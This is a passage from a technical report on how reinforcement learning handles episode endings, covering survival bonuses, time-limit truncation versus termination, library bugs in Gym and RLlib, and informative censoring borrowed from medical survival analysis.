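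They write that adding a constant encourages survival without changing the best behaviour as the discriminator defines it, but this claim doesn't hold when runs vary in length, as they did for Kobayashi's pendulum. Like any survival bonus, the constant can also be too large. As they raised the target, the cars generally crashed less, but beyond a certain point the cars also drove less like the people in the recordings.

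Robotics researchers also continue to treat endings specially. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a large robot policy with a reward learned from demonstrations. The reward is positive for the expert's actions in familiar states, so it could encourage a robot to hover beside the goal. In their simulations, the environment's success signal triggers an absorbing state. The learner therefore gets information beyond the demonstrations, because the signal also marks when it has finished.

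### Learning from comparisons

People can also teach an agent by judging its behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers. If A and B are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

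eᴬ/(eᴬ + eᴮ)

If clips A and B have the same length, adding a constant to every reward raises their totals equally and leaves the probability unchanged. The constant therefore cannot be inferred from the answers, even though it can determine whether an agent gains by ending an episode. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero because the data did not determine their level.

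DERAIL includes two tests in which every step earns the same reward, so clips of equal length always tie. The preference learner that Freire and colleagues tested ignored the endings and kept its random starting reward. Some runs matched the expert, and others did no better than chance.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all variable-length episodes. They said that an ending at a fall or a death carries information about the task, which would have confounded a test of learning from human preferences alone. In the robot tasks, they let the episode continue after a fall and added a penalty to the task's true reward. The agent never saw that reward and had to learn about the penalty from the preference comparisons. In the Atari games, they still restarted the game after a loss but hid the signal, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. When a program stood in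 for the human judge, it penalized the hidden endings in every game except Pong. Without that penalty, losing could simply have given the agent a fresh start.

### What fixed-length episodes cost

The documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, recommends fixed-length episodes for all tests of reward and imitation learning. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches a hilltop, and in CartPole, it ends when a pole falls. According to the documentation, a learner can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. The absorbing-state correction gives every algorithm equal access to the information the endings reveal but does not remove it. By default, the library does not allow adversarial or preference-based learners to train on episodes of varying length. It does not check episode length for behavioural cloning, which copies individual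 steps and so cannot exploit the endings.

In related work, *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes test versions of popular tasks without episode boundaries or other accidental clues, such as a score on the screen. To hide an ending, the seals software can either freeze the environment, ignoring the agent's actions and returning a fixed observation and reward, or restart the task without reporting that it has ended.

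Neither method hides the ending completely. A learner can notice that the observation has stopped changing, and the developers acknowledge on GitHub that a hidden restart may leak information through the sudden jump from the last observation of one episode to the first of the next.

Both methods also change the task. If a robot needs 20 steps to open a door and every episode lasts 200, freezing the environment makes 90% of the data useless for learning to open doors. Restarting keeps the data useful but changes the task to opening as many doors as possible in 200 steps, and a failed attempt may return the robot to a better position. Christiano and colleagues let the simulation run on, which avoids both problems but can fill the data with robots lying on the ground. DeepMimic avoids this by ending the episode when the robot falls. The library's documentation acknowledges that episodes of varying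 length tend to speed up training.

Users can override the library's check, and the documentation suggests when this may be reasonable. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, the ending helps it stay upright but reveals almost nothing about the cube. Researchers who override the check should disclose the hint alongside their results.

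## What goes wrong when a time limit is treated as an ending?

Fixed-length episodes stop the ending from revealing the task, but they also mean that every episode ends on a timer. A common mistake is to treat the timer running out as the end of the task, which set the walking robot's last target at 1 instead of 100. Pardo and colleagues worked out the consequences of this mistake and found that the right correction depends on why the timer is there.

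### Two kinds of time limit

If the limit is part of the task, as in a ten-minute game, the learner has to observe the time left. With n steps left before the action, the targets are

target = r, at every ending, including the time limit

target = r + γV(s′, n − 1), otherwise

Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness. In their experiments it meant adding a single number, the remaining time, to what the agent observes.

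Often the time limit is only a convenience for training. Engineers restart a robot every few hundred steps so that it practises in varied situations, but they want it to keep walking after training. The timer then counts as a truncation, so the target at the time limit is r + γV(s′), as at any other step. The target is r only when the task itself ends. Pardo and colleagues call this method partial-episode bootstrapping. The learner doesn't need to see the clock, because the time limit isn't part of its objective.

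Many programs don't tell the learner how much time remains, yet still set the target to the immediate reward r when time runs out. The same state then receives a high target early in an episode and a low one at the end. The learner can't tell these cases apart, so its estimate settles on an average that is wrong for both.

### Three learners on one grid

Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a small grid with two goals, one with a reward of 50 and the other with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and stops after three steps, or sooner if the agent reaches a goal. The discount factor is 0.99.

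A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. Further away, the time-blind learner runs into trouble. A move can come with three, two or one steps left. In the first two cases the learner bootstraps from the next cell, but in the last case time runs out and the target is just −1. On average,

V(s) = 2/3 × (−1 + γ × best neighbouring value) − 1/3

Two steps from the larger goal, this gives 2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × 49) − 1/3, or about 31.3. If there were no limit, the value would be −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. Repeating the calculation for cells further away, and leaving the smaller goal out of it, gives these values:

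| Steps to the larger goal | No time limit | Three steps left | Time-blind estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 43.1 | 0 | 6.9 |

At five steps, the time-blind estimate is much too low for a task without a limit. It is too high for a three-step task, in which the agent can't reach the goal and should stay where it is.

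With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent always headed for the larger goal. The time-aware agent went to the closest goal if it had time to get there and otherwise stayed put. The time-blind agent always set off for the closest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. Suppose a cell is one step from the smaller goal and five from the larger. Stepping into the smaller goal is worth 19, which is more than an estimate of 6.9 but less than 43.1, the true value without a time limit.

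A Monte Carlo method avoids part of this error because it uses complete returns, so the value of a goal can't spread to cells from which no episode could reach it. But a learner that can't observe the time may still be unable to act well, whatever method it uses. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the Last Moment problem, an agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. In a ten-step episode, jumping at once returns 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping on the last step returns 1. A time-aware agent can learn to wait nine steps and then jump, but an agent that can't observe the time can do no better than never jumping.

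### Falling over the finish line

When the limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on how much time is left. In a test called Queue of Cars, a driver has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue advances the car half the time and is always safe. Overtaking advances it 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. Even with no time limit, a driver who overtakes at every step reaches the exit on only about 35% of runs. It is therefore better to stay in the queue when there is plenty of time, but with only a few steps left, overtaking may be the only way to reach the exit. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance remaining, while the ordinary agents settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

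An agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had 300 steps and could observe how much time remained. The robot hopped forward efficiently, then threw itself forward just before time ran out, in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

The fall earns more reward under a 300-step limit because the agent gains distance and the episode ends before a bad landing can reduce that reward. It is therefore not evidence of a faulty value estimate. Falling is a good solution if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but a bad one if the engineers want a robot that walks.

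*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a racing car. If the race terminates after the last lap, the driver can cross the line on a course that would end in a crash a moment later. If the program treats the finish as a truncation, the driver has a reason to finish in a state from which it could keep racing. The driver will then be a little slower over the laps that count, but safer towards the end.

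Time-blind agents did not learn to jump forward just before time ran out. When Pardo and colleagues removed discounting, training became very unstable, and the time-blind Hopper sometimes stayed in place to collect its survival bonus. They also compared value estimates on a pendulum task with a limit of 1,000 steps. The time-aware agent learned that the expected return falls as less time remains, while the time-blind agent slowly learned a single average for the whole episode.

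### Why the error grows with skill

Whether an episode reaches a fixed time limit depends on how well the agent is doing. A skilled agent reaches it almost every time, while one that keeps falling over rarely lasts that long.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 300 steps. For simplicity, we assume that it falls with the same probability p at every step and that all its steps look alike to the learner. Its true value without a time limit is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). A time-blind learner counts timeouts as falls, so it overestimates the chance of falling at each step.

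| Chance of falling per step | Episodes that reach the limit | True value | Time-blind estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | almost none | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 1% | 5% | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 91.0 | 72.4 |
| 0% | 100% | 100.0 | 75.2 |

The estimate is practically correct for the beginner and off by a quarter for the perfect walker. The mistake also shrinks the apparent benefit of improving. Eliminating a 0.1% risk of falling raises the true value by 9, but it raises the time-blind estimate by less than 3.

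Pardo and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained PPO on 19 standard control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. On tasks such as the simulated walker and humanoid, the agent without this input often did as well as the other at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to timeouts becoming more frequent as the agents improved.

The gains from partial-episode bootstrapping were larger when the goal was to keep going indefinitely. In Hopper, an agent trained only on short episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Pardo and colleagues give the training episode length as 200 steps in their introduction and 300 in describing the experiment, but either way the agent hopped thousands of times longer than it ever had in training. The agent also far outperformed ordinary PPO, including a version trained on episodes of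 1,000 steps.

Another experiment used a task with no natural ending, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. An agent that treats the time limit as the end of the task has little reason to prepare for the second target. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one without it.

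Reda and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm, TD3, and another physics simulator. Bootstrapping at the time limit again helped, most clearly for Ant, a four-legged body, and HalfCheetah, a running one, whose episodes reach the limit more often. HalfCheetah has no rule that ends an episode at a fall, so all its episodes end at the limit.

The effect also appears in training for real robots. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal by simulating thousands of copies at once. A copy restarted when it fell, or after 20 seconds. The critic could learn to predict falls from the robot's movements, but it could not predict timeouts because the observations did not include the time. So when a copy timed out, the researchers added the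 critic's prediction of the future reward to the last reward.

With this correction, total reward was about 10 to 20% higher on both flat and rough ground, and the critic's errors were much smaller. Rudin and colleagues note that training can succeed without it. The mistake persists partly because the program doesn't crash and the robot still learns to walk, though less well.

Pardo and colleagues suggest several other reasons why time-blind agents often do reasonably well. The limit may be so long that episodes rarely reach it. The agent may infer the time from another observation, such as how far it has travelled, or it may rarely see the same state at different times. A low discount factor also makes the missing rewards matter less.

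### Old timeouts in the agent's memory

The link between skill and timeouts causes a further problem for agents that learn from stored experience. Many algorithms store past steps in a large replay buffer and reuse them repeatedly during training. This relies on old steps still being good examples of how the world works.

A falsely recorded ending breaks that assumption. An agent that spends a whole 200-step episode in its starting cell records one ending there in 200 steps. If it later learns to leave immediately, episodes never end in that cell again, but the old endings remain in the buffer, so the learner trains on conflicting records of the same cell.

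Earlier researchers found that a large replay buffer could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in one of the original tests, a grid with a fixed start and goal, a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When the agent bootstrapped at timeouts, it learned much faster, and buffer size made almost no difference.

The negative rewards make the mistake worse. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, a cell 30 steps from the goal is worth −30 under the best policy. If time runs out as the agent leaves that cell, treating the timeout as an ending sets the target at −1. Places where the agent once ran out of time then look better than places near the goal, and a large buffer keeps those records longer. The result comes from one small grid, so it doesn't show that timeouts explain every problem with large buffers.

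### Why the mistake persists in software

Most researchers do not write these calculations themselves. They connect a ready-made task to a ready-made learning program, and many of those programs relied on the old "done" signal alone. Gymnasium gives the faulty calculation in one line:

target = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)

Setting "done" to 1 removes the estimate of future rewards, whether the robot fell or the timer ran out. The corrected line replaces "done" with "terminated", which stays at 0 when the episode ends only because of the time limit.

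The old software recorded the reason for an ending, but in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a well-known learning algorithm. Only one, from Google's TensorFlow Agents, handled timeouts correctly. The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* state that most deep reinforcement learning implementations are incorrect for this reason.

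The developers could have added the missing information without breaking old programs. They decided against it because those programs would have kept running without using the information, and nobody would have had a reason to correct them. Splitting the signal in two made old code fail until someone changed it.

A programmer can still undo the benefit of separate signals in one line of code. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* offers a "simple migration" that merges the two signals back into "done", alongside a better one that keeps them apart. The task's code can also send the wrong signal. In the forum thread *Migrating from StableBaselines3, not able to reproduce results*, a user describes accidentally marking a step limit as a termination. The value function collapsed in two different learning libraries, and the user had not known that the choice of signal mattered.

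Differences in how libraries handle time limits can also distort comparisons between algorithms. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. The three best still differed significantly in nine games. One of these three allowed longer episodes by default, and when the researchers set the same limit for all of them, the differences disappeared in three of the nine games. After the researchers reported the results, developers of two of the libraries found further inconsistencies that might explain the other six, including one in how timeouts were handled.

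*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. Yet RLlib, a large and widely used library, still contained a version of the old mistake.

The first sign was a related fault that a user reported in 2025 in a forum thread titled *PPO bug*. RLlib adds an artificial step to the end of each recorded episode to hold a final value estimate. It marked both this step and the one before it as "terminated". PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how far it relies on real rewards before falling back on estimates. With λ at zero, the misplaced mark stopped a reward at the end of an episode from affecting the values of earlier states. If an agent passed through states A, B and C and earned 1 at the end, the program learned a value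 of 1 for C and 0 for A and B.

In *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* (January 2026), the contributor MatthewCWeston proposed a repair for this fault and a second one. RLlib was marking the artificial step as terminated in every episode, including those that had only been cut off.

One of the library's maintainers tested the program on a counter that rises from 0 to 10, with a reward of 1 per step. When a recording ran to the end, the target for the sixth step was 4.90, the discounted sum of the five rewards still to come. When a recording stopped right after that step, the target was 1, but it should have been 1 plus the discounted estimated value of the next state.

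The maintainer agreed that the marks were wrong, and another user wrote that the error seemed to have a massive effect on their group's results. Fixing it took care because another algorithm in the library appeared to depend on the old marks. In late January the contributors were still discussing how to make both algorithms work.

### Where the last estimate comes from

Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces the missing rewards with a prediction, so it works only as well as the prediction. The learner can predict those rewards well only if it has been trained on episodes that continued past a state similar to the one in which time ran out.

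Suppose the reward is at a goal 100 steps from the only starting point, and every episode stops after 50 steps, so no episode reaches it. The program bootstraps from the last state, but if all its value estimates began at zero, this adds zero, the same as if it had treated the time limit as an ending.

If episodes instead start at random points along the route, those that begin 30 steps from the goal can reach it and give the learner a sound estimate for the later part of the route. The learner can then use that estimate when other episodes stop there, which gradually carries the information back to the beginning. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states for this reason. They also say that using an estimate this way is valid for any early ending the task did not cause, although this needs more care if the cut-off depends on conditions the learner can't observe.

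Engineers can avoid the estimate by continuing the run until the missing rewards are negligible, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* does. This requires extra simulation and doesn't work for recordings that someone else has already stopped.

Experiments with shorter blocks also suggest that a bootstrapped estimate isn't always better than a complete return. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compares PPO trained on 128-step blocks, with bootstrapping at the end of each, with PPO trained on full episodes without bootstrapping. Bootstrapping was essential on HalfCheetah and helped on Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, but seemed to hurt on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole.

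The problem is hardest to avoid when researchers have only a fixed set of recordings. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that kept trying a task until they succeeded or ran out of time. The recordings show whether an arm succeeded, but not whether an arm that ran out of time was about to succeed. Counting every timeout as a failure makes the policy look worse than it is.

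Their method starts with the successful recordings, where the number of steps to success is known. A state k steps from success receives the value 1 − 2γᵏ, which is −1 at success and approaches 1 as k grows. The method then looks for states in the timed-out recordings that also occur in successful ones. Those states take on the lower, better value, and so, to a lesser degree, do the states that led up to them. If a timed-out recording shares no states with a successful one, all its states keep the value 1, as though the arm would never have finished.

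The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks and a real robot arm that people controlled remotely to fold a towel. Half the recordings in each set were successes. The method was the best at recognising when an arm was on its way to success, and on the towel task it scored more than twice as high as the next-best method. But it was the worst at recognising states from runs that timed out. Camera images are never exactly the same, so a neural network has to estimate which states are similar, and it sometimes carried over high estimates from a successful run to a hopeless one.

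The method's advantage was smaller on a task in which the arm had to fit a square nut over a peg. Successful and unsuccessful runs often looked the same until the nut slipped. This policy had never learned to pick the nut up again, so the method had few recoveries from which to learn what might have happened with more time.

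## What if the cut-off depends on how the episode was going?

A fixed timer stops every episode at the same step, whether it is going well or badly. Other cut-offs depend on how the episode is going. A supervisor may stop a robot because it looks unsteady, and a patient may leave a drug trial because the drug isn't helping. The stopped episodes may then have been heading for worse results than the finished ones, so the finished ones are a poor guide to what would have happened after the cut-off. Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades.

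### Patients who leave a trial

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes a trial of 164 lung cancer patients who all received radiotherapy after surgery, some with chemotherapy as well. The researchers wanted to know how long patients went before the cancer returned. Some patients were still free of cancer when the study ended, and others had lost contact with the researchers. Both groups' records were censored, meaning the researchers knew only that the time to relapse was longer than the time on record.

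The Kaplan-Meier method, the standard way to draw a survival curve, uses each patient's record for as long as it lasts. At each relapse, it calculates the share of patients still under observation who did not relapse then, and multiplies these shares together.

Suppose a trial has ten patients. One relapses in the first month, two lose contact in the second, one relapses in the third, and the other six stay well. Nine out of ten patients get past the first relapse, and six out of the remaining seven get past the second. The estimated chance of going three months without a relapse is

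9/10 × 6/7 = 0.77

We would get the same answer by assuming that each missing patient had a 6/7 chance of staying well, since (6 + 2 × 6/7)/10 is also 0.77. The right figure is 0.8 if both missing patients stayed well and 0.6 if both relapsed.

The method therefore assumes that patients who leave would have fared like those who stay. Clark and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when patients withdraw because the drug is toxic or their condition is getting worse. They add that the error is likely to be very small if few patients leave.

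### Three kinds of cut-off

A cut-off is completely random if its probability is the same for every episode, regardless of how the episode has gone or what would have come next. A power failure in the laboratory is a fair example.

A cut-off is ignorable if its probability depends only on what has been observed. A doctor might withdraw every patient whose recorded blood pressure passes a certain limit. These patients may be sicker than the rest, but once we know their blood pressure, the withdrawal tells us nothing more about their future. In symbols,

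P(cut-off | record, unseen outcome) = P(cut-off | record)

A cut-off is informative if this equation fails, so that its probability depends on the unseen outcome even given the whole record. For example, a patient may leave because she feels a decline that no test has picked up.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the last two kinds for reinforcement learning, where the unseen outcome is the next reward and state. It also proves that estimates based only on the observed steps stay sound under ignorable cut-offs but can go wrong under informative ones.

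Statisticians differ in how they use these words. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* describes trials that close after a set number of events, such as deaths. The closing date therefore depends on how the patients fare. The paper calls this censoring informative, but the usual methods still work. In this report's terms, the cut-off is ignorable because it depends on deaths the researchers have already recorded.

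Bootstrapping makes the same assumption as the Kaplan-Meier curve, but separately for each state. When something cuts off an episode in state s′, the target is r + γV(s′), and the learner has obtained V(s′) from episodes that continued from that state. The target is right only if

average return from s′ after a cut-off = average return from s′ without one

where the left side means the return the episode would have gone on to earn.

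*Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis* (Maystre and Russo, 2022) shows that a program can learn survival chances by bootstrapping, just as it learns values. This works because the chance of surviving k more steps from one state equals the average chance of surviving k − 1 steps from the next.

In one of Maystre and Russo's examples, ten patients receive each of several treatments, and each patient then becomes either healthy or sick. A healthy patient has a 2% risk of dying at each step and a sick one 4%, and the records stop after five steps. Only about one patient in ten dies within that time, which is too few deaths to judge any one treatment well. Bootstrapping pools the healthy patients from all the treatments to learn how they fare, and does the same for the sick ones. For each treatment, the program then only has to learn how many patients became healthy. It ranked the treatments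 more accurately as more were added, although each still had only ten patients.

This pooling works because all healthy patients face the same risk, whichever treatment they had. Maystre and Russo note that predicting directly from each patient's starting state may be less biased if the recorded states leave out something that matters.

The same caution applies to cut-offs. A supervisor might stop a robot because of an error message that appeared ten steps earlier. The message is in the log, so the cut-off is ignorable given the full record. But if the robot's current observation does not include the message, its value estimate cannot reflect the message. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest adding such history to the state.

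### A supervisor who stops failing episodes

Suppose a robot attempts a task 1,000 times. In 500 episodes the robot works properly and would earn 10 at the end. In the other 500, a part is working loose and the robot would earn −10. The learner's observations are the same in both cases, but a supervisor can hear the loose part rattle, and she stops 400 of the 500 failing episodes before the reward arrives. Ignoring discounting, the average return without the supervisor would be 0, which is the value the learner is meant to find.

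The learner sees 500 results of 10, which add up to 5,000, and 100 results of −10, which add up to −1,000. Its estimate depends on what it does with the other 400 episodes:

| Treatment of the stopped episodes | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|
| Score them as 0 | (5,000 − 1,000 + 0)/1,000 | 4 |
| Discard them | (5,000 − 1,000)/600 | 6.67 |
| Bootstrap from the same-looking state | V = (5,000 − 1,000 + 400V)/1,000 | 6.67 |
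| Score them as −10 | (5,000 − 1,000 − 4,000)/1,000 | 0 |

In the third row, the learner fills each gap with its own estimate for a state that looks the same. If that estimate starts at 0, it rises to 4 after the first round of learning, 5.6 after the second and 6.24 after the third, and eventually settles at 6.67. Bootstrapping here amounts to assuming that the stopped episodes would have gone like the finished ones, so it gives the same answer as discarding them.

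Scoring the stopped episodes as −10 works only because the supervisor never stops a sound one and we know the exact score a failure would get. If she also stopped 100 sound episodes by mistake, this rule would give (4,000 − 1,000 − 5,000)/1,000 = −2.

The estimate gets worse as the supervisor gets better at her job. If she stops a fraction q of the failing episodes, discarding them gives

10q/(2 − q)

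This is 3.33 when she catches half the failures, 6.67 when she catches 80%, and 10 when she catches them all.

These errors can change what the learner does. If a safe alternative always returns 3, the learner should take it, but estimating the risky task's value at 4 or 6.67 would lead it to choose that task instead.

Discarding stopped episodes can also make training favour a worse policy because its failures get stopped. Suppose a more careful policy succeeds 70% of the time, and its failures are silent, so the supervisor never stops one. Its true value and its estimate are both 7 − 3 = 4. The first policy succeeds half the time, but its failures rattle, so its estimate is 6.67.

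Collecting more data does not remove the bias that an outcome-dependent cut-off can cause. Wang, Xu and colleagues simulated records in which a high reward made dropout more likely. When dropout depended on the reward already received, estimates from the observed steps were nearly unbiased. When it depended on the reward about to arrive, which is called informative dropout, they were too low by about 0.6. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Under informative dropout, the intervals contained it in 90% of experiments with 500 records each, but in only 82% of those with 1,000, because the additional records narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

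### When the trouble shows before the stop

Now suppose the robot has a warning light that the learner can see. It comes on in every failing episode, one step before the supervisor decides whether to intervene. The supervisor still stops 400 of the 500 failing episodes, but she picks them at random from the episodes with the light on.

The 100 failing episodes that run on all return −10, so the learner gives the warning-light state a value of −10. It can use this value in the 400 stopped episodes as well. Half of all episodes lead from the start to the warning light and the other half to a state worth 10, so the value of the start is

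0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

Bootstrapping now gives the right answer, even though the supervisor has stopped just as many episodes. The cut-off is ignorable because its probability depends only on the light.

Discarding the stopped episodes still gives 6.67, because it removes 400 steps in which the light came on. The light actually comes on half the time, but it comes on only 100 times in the remaining 600 episodes.

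This is a serious limitation for methods that learn only from complete episodes. A Monte Carlo learner has to drop the stopped episodes or make up a score for them, unless it gives extra weight to the failures that ran to the end. Many methods for training language models work similarly. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes one in which a model makes several attempts at the same task, tests score each attempt as a whole, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The method does not estimate the value of a half-finished attempt, so it cannot use a warning sign along the way in place of a missing result.

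Bootstrapping can still fail if the supervisor has information that the warning light doesn't show. Suppose the 500 failing episodes consist of 100 mild faults that would return −2 and 400 severe ones that would return −12. The average is still −10. If the supervisor stops all the severe ones, the learner sees only the mild outcomes and values the warning light at −2. The estimate for the start becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.

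It also fails if she stops every episode in which the light comes on. The learner then has no results from that state, and bootstrapping from it only sets the estimate equal to itself:

V(light) = V(light)

Any number satisfies this equation. If the estimate began at 0, it stays there, and the start gets a value of 5. A neural network might instead carry over the value of 10 from the state without the light, because the two states look almost the same, and the start would then get a value of 10. The cut-off is ignorable even here, since it depends only on the light, but nobody has observed what happens after the cut-off.

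For this reason, statisticians also require every kind of case to have some chance of avoiding the cut-off. Goldberg and Kosorok (2012), in *Q-Learning with Censored Data*, developed a method for choosing cancer treatments from incomplete records. They assume that dropout is unrelated to a patient's condition or survival time, and that each patient has some minimum chance of staying in the study until its time limit. They estimate survival only up to that limit, because the study has no data on what happens later.

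### Which causes are harmless?

Engineers can classify a cut-off by asking whether the stopped episodes would have gone differently from episodes that looked the same to the learner but continued.

| Cause | Usual kind of cut-off | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Timer with a fixed number of steps | Ignorable | A limit in minutes may catch slow, difficult episodes more often |
| Simulator crash | Completely random, if the machine or network is at fault | Informative if the agent's hidden trouble causes the crash |
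| Safety stop | Informative, if the supervisor sees more than the learner | Ignorable if both see the same warning signs |
| User who quits | Informative | Ignorable if the conversation shows why the user left |
| Budget that hard tasks exhaust | Informative, if the difficulty is hidden | Ignorable if the learner can see the difficulty and its own progress |

Software for training language models often treats several of these causes alike. *VSearcher* (2026), which trains an agent to search for information in text and images, applies one filter to attempts that grow too long, use too many tools, run out of time or hit an unexpected error. It uses these attempts only to calculate advantages. An unexpected error can occur in any attempt, but attempts at hard questions are more likely to reach the tool limit. The time limit of two and a half hours also affects attempts unevenly, because heavy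 computer use slows down those that call many tools.

Technical faults are common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an early audit of a coding model in which roughly 16% of rollouts contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the model works. Some engineers discard such rollouts, as *ClawGym II* (2026) does after connection errors and failed start-ups. This does not bias the average if the faults occur at random. But an agent can also crash its own sandbox, for example by writing a program that fills the memory, and discarding that episode hides a real failure.

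Scoring every fault as a failure is just as risky. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a first run in which 30 episodes counted as failures because the connection to the model had broken. In a later test, the service that interpreted camera images went offline. The agent answered that vision was down, and the grading program marked this as a failure too.

The researchers now treat any episode with a connection error in the vision service as inconclusive and run it again, whatever its outcome. If they reran only the failures, the agent's score would be too high. Rerunning the episode also keeps its task in the data, whereas discarding it could remove the tasks that take longest, since those are most exposed to faults.

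*Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other agents, contains a case in which false failures entered the training data. Automatic health checks cancelled 224 of one agent's 455 trials because of an identification mismatch. The agent then trained a model on 72 recorded attempts, including 26 cancelled trials with a reward of zero. The model solved 9 software problems, down from 33 before training. The agent made several other mistakes, such as leaving the tools' output out of the training text, so the false zeros may explain only part of the decline.

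People can leave early for opposite reasons. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who move to another hospital because their treatment isn't working. Their records end early, and they were more likely than other patients to stop taking the drug. In intensive care, patients may leave early because they are recovering. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that about 72% of the sepsis patients in a large hospital database lacked a complete treatment record for the study period, mostly because of early discharge. A person who closes a chat with a language model may have found the answer or given up. A fixed penalty for every early departure would be wrong for one of these groups.

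### Why the records can't settle the question

The robot's records show 500 results of 10, 100 results of −10 and 400 stopped episodes. These numbers fit equally well with the supervisor who listens for rattling parts and with one who stops 40% of all episodes at random, in a task where about 833 of the 1,000 episodes are sound. The random supervisor would stop about 333 sound episodes and 67 failing ones, leaving the same records. In that case the true value is 6.67, and discarding the stopped episodes is correct.

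The records could also come from a supervisor who mistakenly stops only episodes that would have ended well. The 400 missing results would then all be 10, and the true value would be 8. If every return is either 10 or −10, the records show only that the value lies between 0 and 8.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved a general result of this kind. He considered several possible causes of death, where death from one cause prevents researchers from seeing when the others would have killed the person. Some model in which the causes are independent will fit any such records perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the causes are independent.

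In Tsiatis's example, two causes of death are linked. If only the first cause existed, 37% of individuals would survive to age 10, in arbitrary units. With the weaker of the two links he considered, a calculation that assumes the causes are independent would give 14%, even if done without error.

More detailed records can make the assumption easier to believe. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* notes that adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics probably removes much of the dependence, though the data can never confirm that none remains. Researchers need to know what led to the cut-offs, such as what the supervisor could hear and what instructions she had.

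They can also check how much their conclusion depends on the missing results. *Early analgesic response to interventional pain procedures in hospitalized patients* compares the survival of cancer patients whose pain did or did not respond to treatment. The difference had a P value of 0.13 with ordinary censoring of the patients who lost contact, 0.21 assuming they all survived the year, and 0.026 assuming they all died on the day of last contact. Only the last is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

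The best remedy is to find out what happened to some of the missing cases. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 165,464 adults receiving HIV treatment in Zambia. Clinic records showed that 1% had died, but 17% had lost contact. Health workers searched for a random sample of 2,892 of these missing patients by telephone and in person. They established whether 2,163 were alive, and found that about 17% of the missing patients had died. Correcting for these deaths raised the estimated risk of dying within two years from 1.9% to 7.0%. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because the health workers could not trace a quarter of the sample, and those patients may differ from the ones they found.

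Engineers can do the same in a simulator by letting a random sample of the stopped episodes continue. If they let 40 of the robot's 400 stopped episodes continue and all 40 returned −10, the supervisor was clearly not stopping episodes at random. This is harder with a real robot, because letting a failing episode continue may cause the damage the supervisor was there to prevent.

### Endings that should count

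Unlike dropping out, a patient's death is a termination, and Goldberg and Kosorok treat it as one. A method that bootstrapped from a patient's last state before death would credit her treatment with years she didn't live.

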